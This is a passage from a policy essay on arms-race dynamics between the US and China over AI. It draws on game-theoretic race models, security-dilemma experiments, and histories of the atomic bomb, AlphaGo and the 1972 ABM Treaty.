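Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, revised the result by adding luck. In their model a lead improves the odds of winning, by an amount that depends on how "decisive" the race is, but doesn't guarantee a win as it did in the earlier model. When both sides can see each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. In one set of simulations, this openness became more dangerous than secrecy only above a decisiveness of 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 on a capability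 scale running to 1.44 gives the leader about a 65% chance of winning.

The researchers illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Openness can also speed up a race, as it did when the launch of Sputnik showed Washington that it was closely behind in space. These cases illustrate the theory but don't test it, since the researchers picked them to fit its categories.

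Several Chinese models are now close to American ones, and developers on both sides publish what their models can do. This openness about capabilities is dangerous if small leads decide the race, but it should help if a company that falls behind can catch up within months. The claim that AI will soon speed up its own development makes a catastrophe look closer, but it also makes a small lead look decisive, which in this model of the race is a reason to cut safety. Sheehan's case for mutual awareness largely avoids this problem because it covers what each side fears and does for safety, as well as how strong its models are.

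Emery-Xu and colleagues also find that when states, on average, consider a disaster to be worse, the expected safety of the race rises, or at least doesn't fall. They had differences between democracies and autocracies in mind, but a leader who has come to fear a disaster more should behave in much the same way. Persuading just one government might therefore do some good, whereas it did none in the simple game, where a government could only race or stop. However, in their model a careful state cuts its own safety when it faces a careless rival. And if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, both sides spend less on safety, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution.

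China's position slightly behind also matters. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another study of technology races, finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Huawei's Xu hoped that catching up would teach Chinese developers about the danger, but in this model they would start taking the risk once they caught up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which put people in a simulated race, points to a different danger in its title, that being behind itself makes people careless.

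### How a frightened government can prove it

So far we have assumed that each government knows which game it is in. In practice, neither can see the other's beliefs, and a government that arms out of fear looks much like one that arms to dominate. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. The Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?* (2022) explains that when one state tries to make itself safer, it makes others less safe, and they respond in kind, which leaves nobody better off.

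The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the security dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Offensive and defensive AI are hard to tell apart, because a model that finds software flaws for its owner to repair can also find them for an attacker. Chen, the spy chief, saw a threat in the American models' abilities alone.

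A state needs to know which kind of rival it faces before it chooses a policy. *Fear Factor* (Glaser, 2024) distinguishes greedy states from insecure ones. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state by building up strength and showing resolve, but the same policy can frighten an insecure state into competing harder.

Andrew Kydd, who studies trust between states, modelled how an insecure state might show that it is trustworthy. In the model, trustworthy states prefer cooperating to exploiting a cooperative rival, untrustworthy states don't, and neither can tell which kind it faces. A trustworthy state can make a sacrifice that an untrustworthy one would find too great to copy, which political scientists call a costly signal. The sacrifice has to be large enough to be credible, but not so large that a trustworthy state is afraid to make it.

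The simple game shows why a government can't prove its sincerity just by spending money. Suppose both governments will race unless one makes a gesture that persuades the other to hold back. A government that believes the risks are 40% and 50% gains 40 from the gesture, because it gets 70 instead of 30. A government that sees no risk and secretly plans to race alone also gains 40, because it gets 100 instead of 60. Both would spend up to the same amount, so the other side can't tell from the spending which one is honest. A useful signal must hurt a lying government more than an honest one. Delaying a large training run does this, because lost time does more harm to a government that plans to win the race than to one that plans to stop. Limits on missile defence similarly do the most harm to a side that is thinking of striking first. Anthropic's six-week delay was a gesture of this kind, but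 a company made it, and Beijing had mainly the company's word for it.

In *Signaling under the Security Dilemma*, Yoder and Haynes tested Kydd's model in a laboratory experiment. Signals changed behaviour in the direction the model predicted, but people cooperated significantly less often than predicted. Reassurance also depended heavily on how much the players trusted each other beforehand. That is discouraging for Washington and Beijing, because it suggests that signals work least well between governments that distrust each other, even though those governments need them most.

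Leaders also differ in how they read signals. In a 2018 experiment with members of Israel's parliament, Keren Yarhi-Milo, Joshua Kertzer and Jonathan Renshon found that costly signals affected how the politicians judged another side's resolve. How credible they found the signals depended on their general outlook on foreign policy, not on their political or military experience. In a 2025 experiment, Kertzer and other colleagues found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed their minds less in response to new information. Both experiments were about resolve, and a signal of restraint may work differently. Still, the results suggest that the Standing Committee's first impression of American motives could be hard to change.

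### Seeing the rival's point of view

Perhaps it would help if each side imagined how it looks to the other. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), a pair of survey experiments on the Chinese and American publics. Abbe (2026) gives the fullest summary in *Perceiving a Competitor*, a monograph for the US Army War College. In 2016 the researchers gave people in both countries two conflict scenarios, one in the South China Sea and one around Hawaii. They asked some participants to consider the other side's perceptions first, then compared those participants with the rest on how they wanted their own country to respond.

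People in both countries thought their own side was acting defensively and the other offensively. The effect was stronger in China, where respondents saw American intentions far more negatively than Americans saw Chinese ones. Considering the other side's view made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate in response. They read the American concession as weakness, and thinking about the American view made them even more likely to see American actions as signs of resolve rather than trust.

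Abbe suggests that Americans may have moved closer to the Chinese pattern since 2016. The share who called China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024. Views have softened a little since then. The share with a favourable opinion of China rose from 14% in 2023 to 27% in 2026, but 71% still have an unfavourable one.

Other prompts haven't worked much better. Bell and Quek (2025), in *How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?*, ran parallel experiments in both countries in early 2020 and again in mid-2023. They reminded people of four things that theorists expect to ease the security dilemma: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, economic ties, nuclear weapons, and how each side's fear increases the other's. None of these easily reduced the sense of threat. The fourth reminder is close to what many advocates of dialogue want to explain to Beijing.

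Some evidence points the other way. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025) reanalysed data from Chinese and American experiments and found that taking the other side's perspective reduced the desire to escalate. *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* surveyed nearly 5,000 Americans and asked some of them to adopt the viewpoint of China's or India's leader. It argues that this kind of empathy raises support for international agreements, but that party loyalty undercuts the effect. Baker (2019), in *The empathic foundations of security dilemma de-escalation*, argues that empathy among American officials helped to ease tensions with Iran. Baker's evidence comes from officials, who can keep testing their picture of the other side in negotiations, whereas survey respondents have to rely on what they already believe.

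The surveys are worth considering even though ordinary citizens don't make AI policy, because Kertzer's 2022 review of 162 paired experimental treatments found that political scientists tend to exaggerate how differently elites and the public make decisions. The surveys' subject matter is a better reason for caution than who answered them. In the South China Sea, what one side gives up the other may gain, and neither scenario was about a disaster that would ruin both.

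Abbe describes an experiment in which students in Zhejiang who took a partner's perspective sent the partner more money when the task was cooperative and less when it was competitive. Jason Pierce and colleagues call perspective-taking a "relational amplifier" because it strengthens whatever relationship already exists. If Chinese officials see AI as a contest, asking them to imagine how Washington sees it may well increase their suspicion. It is more likely to help if they already believe that both countries could lose.

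## Stalin and the atomic bomb, AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan: awareness that sped up a race

In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about the atomic bomb while the two countries were still allies. Nobody took his advice. Stalin learned how much the bomb mattered when the Americans used it on Hiroshima, and he responded by building one as fast as he could. Some people tell a similar story about China and AI, with AlphaGo's victories at the board game Go in place of Hiroshima.

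### Bohr's proposal

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the secret American and British bomb project had got. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that built the bomb, said in a 1964 lecture (text in Meade's *J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2023) that Bohr expected the alliance to break up after the war and an unprecedented arms race to follow. Bohr wanted someone with President Roosevelt's authority to talk to Stalin privately, before there was a bomb, about how the allies would control it together.

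Bohr's *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950) includes parts of the memoranda he had written for Roosevelt. In July 1944 he argued that any temporary advantage from the bomb might matter less than a "perpetual menace to human security". He thought control would require governments to open up their science, industry and military preparations, which they would hardly do without a guarantee of security in return. He also thought the allies could judge each other's sincerity only by asking what each would concede, so an approach to Moscow would test Soviet intentions as well as warn of the danger. In March 1945 he added that the approach couldn't wait, because if the Americans raised the matter only when their preparations were well advanced, it might look like "an attempt at coercion".

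Churchill met Bohr in the spring of 1944, and it went so badly that Bohr could hardly talk. Roosevelt was friendlier in August. But in September Roosevelt and Churchill (1944), in *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal*, agreed to keep the project in the utmost secrecy and make sure Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". They seem to have thought Bohr wanted to tell the world about the project, when he wanted to tell Stalin. Vannevar Bush (1944), who directed American wartime science, recorded an even stranger version of Bohr's ideas in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, which involved disclosing the bomb immediately, threatening Germany with it and keeping the peace through British and American control.

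A group of project scientists in Chicago tried again in June 1945. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that the Soviet Union would "shudder" as much as anyone at the possible destruction of Moscow and Leningrad, so only mistrust stood in the way of an agreement. This is an early description of the assurance problem. The report said that bombing a Japanese city without warning would deepen the mistrust, and proposed showing the weapon to United Nations representatives in a desert or on a barren island. Without an agreement, it predicted, the race would begin in earnest "not later than the morning after our first demonstration", and other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years.

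The Interim Committee, which advised on the bomb, recommended on 21 June that the United States use it on Japan without warning. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2005) finds that neither the committee nor its scientific panel seriously considered the Chicago group's ideas about international control. But Oppenheimer, who sat on the panel, recalled that the committee agreed at that meeting to talk to the allies about the future, perhaps at the coming Potsdam summit, before using the bomb.

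### Potsdam and Hiroshima

On 24 July 1945, President Truman walked around the conference table at Potsdam and mentioned to Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. There is no official record of the exchange (Office of the Historian, *Editor's Note*). Truman remembered Stalin saying he hoped the Americans would make good use of it against the Japanese. The British foreign secretary remembered Stalin thanking Truman, and Stalin's interpreter remembered only a nod. Truman did not raise the question of how to control the weapon in any of these accounts.

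Stalin already knew about the project. In October 1941 a Soviet spy in London had passed on a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. Moscow did nothing with it, the historian David Holloway explains in *David Holloway's Interview* (Atomic Heritage Foundation, 2018). The German army was approaching the city, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, suspected a trap because the London spies' information seemed too good. Stalin ordered a small research project in September 1942. By May 1945 spies had sent important information about plutonium and the design of the American bomb, yet that month the Soviet project's leaders asked for only another 400 people for their main laboratory.

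The Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995), summarising Holloway's book on the subject, says that Stalin, Beria and Foreign Minister Molotov did not understand how important the bomb would soon be in international relations, even though a spy had reported the plan to use it on Japan. Holloway said in 2018 that he had seen no document showing that Moscow knew of this plan. If Moscow didn't know, the leaders' lack of urgency is easier to understand. According to three Soviet memoirs, Stalin said at Potsdam that the project must speed up, but he made it a crash programme only after Hiroshima.

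On 20 August, two weeks after the bombing, the Soviet State Defense Committee (1945) put Beria in charge of a special committee with authority over research, uranium supplies and the construction of a bomb, and told him to organise more spying. Stalin told the project's scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, to spare no expense, although the country had just lost 26 or 27 million people. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project in one way or another, about 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium in East Germany. The first Soviet bomb, based on the stolen plutonium design, exploded on 29 August 1949, 20 months behind schedule but several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable.

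Stalin had grasped the bomb's political power. Holloway writes in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that Stalin saw its use on Japan as a move against the Soviet Union, meant to give Washington the upper hand in the postwar settlement. He didn't expect another big war for twenty or thirty years, and he told a British journalist that atomic bombs were for frightening people with weak nerves. In terms of the simple game, Hiroshima made losing the race look much worse to Stalin without making the race look more likely to end in disaster for both sides.

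### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a serious American offer to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. An international authority would own or manage all potentially dangerous atomic activities, starting with the raw material. *Evatt to Chifley and Makin*, a message to the Australian government, reports Baruch's words that countries that broke the rules would face "immediate, swift and sure punishment". No member of the Security Council would be able to veto the punishment. The Department of Energy's *International Control* notes that an earlier American draft had left out enforcement to avoid suggesting that Washington mistrusted Moscow.

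The two sides also disagreed about what should happen first. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the American plan was for the United States to reduce its arsenal in stages, each following a stage of international control. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted a ban on the weapons first. Either order would have left one side exposed. The Soviet Union would have had to submit its project to outside control while the Americans still had bombs, or the Americans would have had to give up their bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building some. In the December vote, ten members of the commission supported the plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan then failed because Moscow had a veto in the Security Council.

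Soviet cables show how Stalin and Molotov handled the talks. Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, published by the Wilson Center, describes a letter that Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a scientific adviser, wrote to Molotov and Beria that October. He warned that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Within a month Stalin had approved a proposal for permanent international inspection. Skobeltsyn probably had some influence on what Moscow proposed, but not on its work to build a bomb.

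Forty years later, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would not have given up his own bomb, and added that Stalin "well understood that Truman would not give up atomic weapons." The third step of the argument fails here because neither government expected the other to hold back. But Stalin may have wanted a bomb whatever Truman did. *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the Baruch Plan's lessons for other technologies, finds that support for radical control schemes can be broad but also tenuous and cynical.

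### How much Stalin's case proves

Nobody tried what Bohr proposed, so Stalin's response isn't evidence that Bohr was wrong. Baruch made his offer in June 1946, after the United States had used two bombs, and Moscow and Washington had not discussed the substance of the problem since Hiroshima. Stalin was responding to a late approach from a country with a monopoly on the bomb, which is roughly what Bohr had warned against.

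There is little reason to think that an early approach would have worked, though. Oppenheimer knew of nothing in Stalin's behaviour that gave "any shred of hope". Holloway agreed with Bohr when he began writing his book but had changed his mind by the end. He told the Atomic Heritage Foundation that Stalin would have wanted a bomb anyway, and might have taken an early disclosure as a threat because it meant the Americans had something he lacked. Holloway still thinks a franker statement at Potsdam would have been better than Truman's hint, and that telling Stalin beforehand might have reduced some of the bitterness that followed.

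The bomb also differs from AI in ways that weaken the comparison. No country has a monopoly on advanced AI like the one the United States had on the atomic bomb in 1945. More importantly, people who warn about loss of control say AI could harm whoever builds it. Nobody gave Stalin a warning of that kind about the bomb, which the Americans could use without harming themselves.

Soviet leaders did come to fear a shared catastrophe after the hydrogen bomb was invented. In March 1954 Premier Georgy Malenkov said that a new world war would mean "the end of world civilization". At the Geneva summit in July 1955, President Eisenhower told the Soviet leaders that a major nuclear war would destroy the Northern Hemisphere. Nikita Khrushchev remembered going home encouraged, thinking that the other side was probably just as afraid. Holloway concludes that by the mid-1950s each nuclear power's leaders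 knew that the others also considered nuclear war unacceptable. This gave both sides a reason to avoid war, but it didn't stop them from building weapons. Four months after the summit, a Soviet test showed that the country could build a full-scale hydrogen bomb.

### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie of China, the world's top player, and Beijing blocked live coverage of the match. On 20 July China's State Council released its national AI plan. Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S* (2017) reported that the defeats had given China a "Sputnik moment", like the shock Americans felt in 1957 when the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The investor Kai-Fu Lee made the comparison famous in a book. In an excerpt on the website of the Canadian broadcaster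 TVO, he stresses that the plan came less than two months after Ke's last game.

That timing counts against the story, at least for Ke's match. DigiChina's *A New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), a full translation, gives the completion date as 8 July, six weeks after the match. A government could hardly devise a strategy for research, industry, education and defence in that time. The Chinese Academy of Engineering had started work on a national AI strategy in 2015, and four government agencies had issued a three-year AI plan in May 2016.

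Lee Sedol's defeat came early enough to influence China's 2017 plan, but so did American policy. In October 2016 the Obama White House published reports on the future of AI and on a national research strategy. The Chinese plan covers many of the same topics, including long-term research, training and safety, and it notes that the major developed countries were already making AI a national strategy. Chinese planners would have had good reason to respond to those strategies even without AlphaGo's win.

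The best evidence for AlphaGo's influence is second-hand. Quartz relays a *New York Times* report in which two unnamed professors who had advised the government said the Go defeats played a role in its ambitions. Their claim is believable but modest. The matches probably helped officials and scientists who already wanted a national plan get attention and money for it.

AlphaGo's wins also gave no warning of danger, because a program that plays Go is harmless. The 2017 plan mentioned risks, but its opening lines stated the aim of building China's "first-mover advantage". Like Hiroshima, the matches can show how a government reacts when it sees that a technology is powerful, but they are little help in predicting how it would react if it believed the technology could be disastrous for everyone.

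### The attention hazard

One objection to warning Beijing is that the warning could speed up the race. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) calls the danger of drawing attention to a particularly powerful idea, even one that is already public, an *attention hazard*. An adversary has countless possibilities to explore, and a warning shows which are worth the effort. Bostrom distinguishes this from an *idea hazard*, where the risk comes from the general idea itself, and a *data hazard*, where it comes from details such as a blueprint.

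Soviet physicists already had the idea of an atomic bomb, and in 1941 two of them calculated that it would need about 10 kilograms of uranium. Spies supplied the data. But Hiroshima drew Stalin's attention and proved that the weapon worked. Franck and colleagues had foreseen this and argued that, if no agreement was possible, the United States should delay revealing the bomb, so that other countries would join the race "only reluctantly" and on the basis of guesswork.

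Bostrom points out that secrecy can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, guessed why, and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

China's leaders have treated AI as a national priority since at least 2017, so they would learn little from a warning that it is powerful. But China's economic planners still compare it to electricity and focus on applying it in industry. They may not have accepted the claim that AI will soon take over AI research and give the first country to reach that point a decisive and lasting lead. An official who came to believe this and feared that China would permanently be second would have a strong reason to move chips and money from industrial uses to developing frontier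 AI.

This is awkward for anyone trying to persuade Beijing, because arguing that loss of control could come soon also means arguing that extremely capable AI could come soon. The warning is less likely to encourage racing if it stresses that the winner probably couldn't control what it had built. Bessent's remark about what happens if China wins implies instead that the winner will dominate. Beijing would probably find the point about control more convincing if it came from Chinese laboratories, given how readily Beria suspected a trap in accurate intelligence from abroad.

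Keeping quiet about the risks wouldn't remove the attention hazard. Stalin responded to the bomb itself, and Chinese officials, so far as AlphaGo influenced them, responded to its victories rather than to warnings about AI. If Americans stopped warning Beijing but kept releasing stronger models, Chinese leaders would still see how powerful AI was becoming, but would hear less about why they might not be able to control it.

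## Missile defence, 1964–1972: how Moscow came to accept limits

In 1972 the Soviet Union and the United States agreed to leave almost all of their people undefended against each other's nuclear missiles. When American scientists proposed something like this in 1964, the head of the Soviet delegation told them it was crazy. The Soviet change of position is encouraging for anyone who hopes to convince a rival government that a race would harm it too, but it is hard to say how much persuasion contributed.

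### Why a shield could make both countries less safe

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) destroys an incoming nuclear missile. A government may build ABMs only to protect its people, but American scientists in the early 1960s thought ABMs would speed up the arms race and make a crisis more likely to end in war (Rani, *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*).

Suppose, for example, that two countries have 200 missiles each, and each thinks this is enough to deter the other. One then builds a shield that might stop 200 missiles, so its rival increases its arsenal to 400 to be sure that 200 would still get through. If the shield stopped only 40 in a war, the country that built it would be hit by 360 missiles instead of 200.

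Suppose each country has 400 missiles and a shield that can stop 200. A country that strikes first might destroy 250 of its rival's missiles on the ground, and its shield could then stop the remaining 150. Both governments can work this out, so in a crisis each has a reason to fire first.

The first of these effects was already visible in the 1960s. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *U.S.-Soviet Discussions* records a meeting in Moscow in December 1967 at which George Rathjens, an American defence analyst, told Soviet scientists that Washington was putting several warheads on each missile in response to Soviet ABMs. Perhaps the Americans were overreacting, he said, but it was happening. The US Air Force also planned heavy nuclear strikes on the anti-missile sites, according to Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile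 Sites* (2017).

### Kosygin's objection

By early 1967, Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, had heard the argument that one side's missile defences would stimulate the other to build new offensive weapons. He told British ministers that he "fully understood the view", according to a British record held by the National Security Archive (1967). He still rejected the argument, saying that if every country could perfect its defences, nuclear war would be neutralised and mankind could live in peace.

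An argument about price offended Kosygin most. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, had said publicly that offensive weapons were cheaper than defensive ones, by which he meant that a shield was futile because an attacker could always cancel it out for less money. Kosygin took this as a reason to keep buying the weapons that kill people. In another British record from the National Security Archive, he asks what kind of philosophy concerned itself with "killing people in the cheapest possible way".

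McNamara tried to convince Kosygin in person on 23 June 1967, over lunch at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey. A photo caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Read's *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State* gives the fullest summary. Kosygin asked what mankind could gain if the two countries gave up ABMs but kept developing other weapons. McNamara replied that he wanted to limit both, and President Johnson repeated this in the afternoon, but Kosygin said he was still shocked by the speech about prices.

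Two days later Johnson asked when and where McNamara could meet Soviet representatives. Kosygin answered that the war in Vietnam and the situation in the Middle East should come first.

Kosygin could follow the reasoning about the arms race and yet object because he thought the Americans were offering a bad deal. The United States still had many more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union in 1967, so a ban on defences alone would have left Moscow exposed to the larger force.

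### The scientists' meetings

The Pugwash Conferences began in 1957 and brought together scientists from the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries to discuss nuclear weapons. Soviet and American scientists then had almost no other chance to discuss security with each other. The biologist Matthew Meselson raised the issue of missile defence in a two-page Pugwash paper in 1963. Even a sympathetic American colleague told him in a letter (Meselson Archive, 1963) that an agreement by both sides to give up missile defence was impossible. The colleague understood that the Soviet physicist Lev Artsimovich thought much the same.

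In January 1964 the proposal reached Moscow through two channels. William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, told the Soviet diplomat Anatoly Dobrynin over lunch that both nations could feasibly give up building a major ABM system. Dobrynin describes the lunch in his memoirs, quoted in PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024). That month, at a Pugwash conference in Udaipur, India, the physicist Murray Gell-Mann, the former White House official Carl Kaysen and the engineer Jack Ruina showed the Soviet delegation a paper on the dangers of defending cities with ABMs.

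Mikhail Millionshchikov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, gave his answer at breakfast the next morning. Gell-Mann recalls in *Meeting Millionshchikov* that he began with Niels Bohr's remark that a correct theory in physics had to be crazy, and said that the paper amply met this requirement. He said that people in Moscow stopped him in the street to ask how Soviet science would protect them from American missiles. The Americans tried not to laugh too loudly when he added that a Soviet government that refused to defend its people would not win a single vote at the next election.

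A smaller group, the Soviet-American Disarmament Study, met that June in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The Harvard chemist Paul Doty chaired the American side. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control*, the Ford Foundation paid for the American committee, Millionshchikov secured the Soviet Academy's cooperation, and the first meeting was off the record.

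Later that summer Millionshchikov went to a particle physics conference in Dubna, near Moscow, and searched the cafeteria until he found Gell-Mann. He reminded Gell-Mann of the paper and of what he had said about it, said "Well, it's not so crazy", and left. Gell-Mann told this story 33 years later, in *Millionshchikov's message to me*, so the exact words may not be reliable. But Rani also reports that two Americans who met Millionshchikov before and after he changed his mind credited the change to the informal meetings in between.

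Persuading Millionshchikov did not bring quick results. According to an unevaluated US intelligence report, the National Security Archive's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967), he thought in late 1966 that he could invite an American group to Moscow to discuss missiles, but he failed to get clearance. The invitation did not come until October 1967, four months after the Glassboro summit.

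### Moscow, December 1967

The guests at the Moscow meeting included Doty, Ruina, Rathjens, President Kennedy's former science adviser Jerome Wiesner, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* shows the Soviet side's close ties to the state. Alexander Shchukin, a radio engineer who spoke often, was deputy chief of the commission that ran the Soviet arms industry. The observers at the back included a first deputy defence minister, a general who handled arms control for the General Staff, and a KGB colonel.

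Shchukin asked whether Soviet ABMs had really triggered the American multiple warheads, and Rathjens answered that they had. Shchukin repeated the Soviet view that defence was perfectly moral. When the Americans suggested keeping ABM systems "thin", he objected that a system too thin to affect the balance would be a cobweb, useless against a missile attack. The rocket engineer Anatoly Blagonravov argued that missiles would become more accurate and more powerful whatever the other side did about defence, but conceded that defences could affect how many missiles a country built.

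Then Millionshchikov recalled Ruina's proposal of 1964. He said the Soviet side had not even thought it necessary to analyse it, because nobody could ask the Soviet public, with its memories of the Second World War, to give up defences while the offensive weapons remained. He said it was the Americans who had changed their position, and he was pleased that they would now discuss both together.

This doesn't fit well with the story that he was converted at Dubna. One explanation is that he was speaking in front of generals and the KGB, and so had good reason to present any agreement as an American concession. But what he said was also partly true. Vladimir Khvostov, a Soviet historian who was there, remembered that the Americans had wanted to discuss defence separately at Udaipur, and Wiesner answered that the Americans had only begun to assess the effect of ABMs at that time. Both sides had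 changed their positions since 1964, and the American change dealt with the objection Kosygin raised at Glassboro.

Millionshchikov still wouldn't take the proposals to the leadership. He said that if he recommended them now, his superiors would examine him like a student, and he didn't want to be unable to answer. So the group drew up a list of questions for further study, such as how to keep an ABM system small, how to weigh it against offensive missiles, and what to do about other nuclear powers.

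### From the study group to the treaty

According to PIR Center, the two governments announced on 1 July 1968 that they intended to negotiate on strategic arms. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia that August delayed the talks. They opened in Helsinki in November 1969, by which time Richard Nixon was president and Kissinger was his national security adviser.

In May 1969 Kissinger advised Nixon that an ABM ban was "probably not in our interest", since it would help the Soviet Union to retaliate after an American first strike. The scientists wanted both sides to keep that ability to retaliate. Nixon and Kissinger wanted an American ABM system, called Safeguard, partly to protect missile sites and partly as a bargaining chip. They planned 12 sites, but in August 1969 the programme survived in the Senate only because the vice president broke a tie. *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*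 (Burr, 2001) covers these events using declassified White House papers.

At Helsinki the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, said he worried that ABMs were destabilising. Kissinger thought Moscow would still prefer a limited system that could stop an attack by a third country, and Nixon wrote in the margin, "This is what they will insist on." In April 1970 the Americans offered to restrict each side to defending its capital. Burr suspects that Nixon and Kissinger expected Moscow to refuse, which would have helped them persuade Congress to fund Safeguard. The Soviet delegation showed interest, and in August it firmly repeated its support. Nixon's officials now worried that if Congress learned of that support, it would refuse to pay for more Safeguard sites.

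Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each side two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of long-range missiles, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. A separate agreement temporarily froze the number of offensive missile launchers. In 1974 the two leaders cut the limit to one site and 100 interceptors per side. The Soviet Union kept the site around Moscow, while the United States kept one in North Dakota, which Congress soon closed. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build defences against countries such as North Korea.

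The treaty probably did little to slow the arms race. Rani points out that neither country had near-term plans for a shield against a full-scale attack, and that the Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing fast after 1972. The agreements also left both sides free to put multiple warheads on their missiles, even though the Americans had blamed ABMs for the development of these weapons. The treaty was more useful politically, because it improved relations and made later arms talks easier.

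### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

The political scientist Matthew Evangelista has made the fullest case that scientists influenced Soviet policy. His *Unarmed Forces* draws on Russian archives and interviews, and concludes that international networks of scientists and activists at times played a crucial role by bringing information and ideas into a closed society. On missile defence, as Rani reconstructs the argument, American scientists convinced influential Soviet colleagues, who had access to Brezhnev, Kosygin and the commission that dealt with arms control. Leaders took notice when a Soviet scientist and a Soviet military official disagreed about anti-ballistic missiles at a 1967 conference. Soviet officials later justified limits in the same terms the scientists had used.

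In a related argument, Emanuel Adler's 1992 article *The emergence of cooperation* describes American experts as an epistemic community, a network of specialists who share beliefs about how something works and what policy should follow. No leader had experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, so leaders' expectations depended on theories and abstract models, which these experts supplied. On this view, the Americans exported a way of thinking about nuclear weapons as well as a proposal.

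People who took part also thought the meetings had mattered. In *Arms Control Physics* (1989), the physicist Frank von Hippel, who later held similar talks with Soviet colleagues, credits Artsimovich and Millionshchikov with helping to persuade their government to accept limits. Millionshchikov himself listed the ABM Treaty among the results of Pugwash in a 1972 assessment that appears in Evangelista's *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (2023). But he ran the Soviet branch of Pugwash and was writing to the Academy's leadership, so he had reason to present the movement as a success.

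The evidence is weakest for the link between the scientists and the Politburo. Rani found very little evidence that scientists appealed directly to the leaders, though Soviet secrecy means such conversations could have happened without leaving a record. Soviet negotiators may also have talked about stability only because Americans understood those terms.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the Moscow system didn't work. In May 1966 a White House official, Spurgeon Keeny, wrote that a very small number of missiles carrying decoys could probably overwhelm it. According to Unredacted, it later emerged that the system could handle only six or seven incoming missiles. By August 1970 the CIA had noticed that Moscow had scaled back its plans, probably because Soviet planners realised that a determined attack would get through. If Soviet leaders knew this, they gave up very little by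 accepting limits, and could have accepted them without believing that ABMs were destabilising.

Cost also gave Moscow a reason to accept limits. Kosygin told Johnson that his government wanted to reduce military spending, and ABMs were expensive. In a statement to NATO allies, *NAC ABM Briefing* (1967), American officials suggested that Moscow might be especially sensitive to warnings about a new round in the arms race, because its boasts about missiles around 1960 had provoked an American build-up that left it worse off. But they also expected that a Soviet government short of money might just build its ABMs more slowly, which would save money without a treaty.

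The American programme gave Moscow a better reason to want a treaty. In 1964 and at Glassboro, the Americans were asking the Soviet Union to stop building something that the United States had not yet decided to build. By December 1967 the Americans had decided to build a light system, officially against China, and by 1969 they had Safeguard. The Soviet Union now had an American system to worry about, and a treaty could stop it. The order of events fits this explanation only loosely. Read records Johnson saying at Glassboro that Kosygin had told him three months earlier that he was prepared to discuss ABMs, so Moscow was open to talks before the American decision. But it had not named a date, and the two governments announced talks only in July 1968, after the Americans had decided to build. Vietnam may also explain some of the delay.

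Bargaining only partly explains Moscow's acceptance of limits. Safeguard was in constant trouble in Congress, so a Soviet government that wanted only to block it could have waited for Congress to cancel it. Instead, Moscow accepted one of the tightest limits on offer almost at once and kept to it. This suggests that it had already lost much of its own interest in a national shield, either because the technology was failing or because its leaders had come to accept the scientists' argument.

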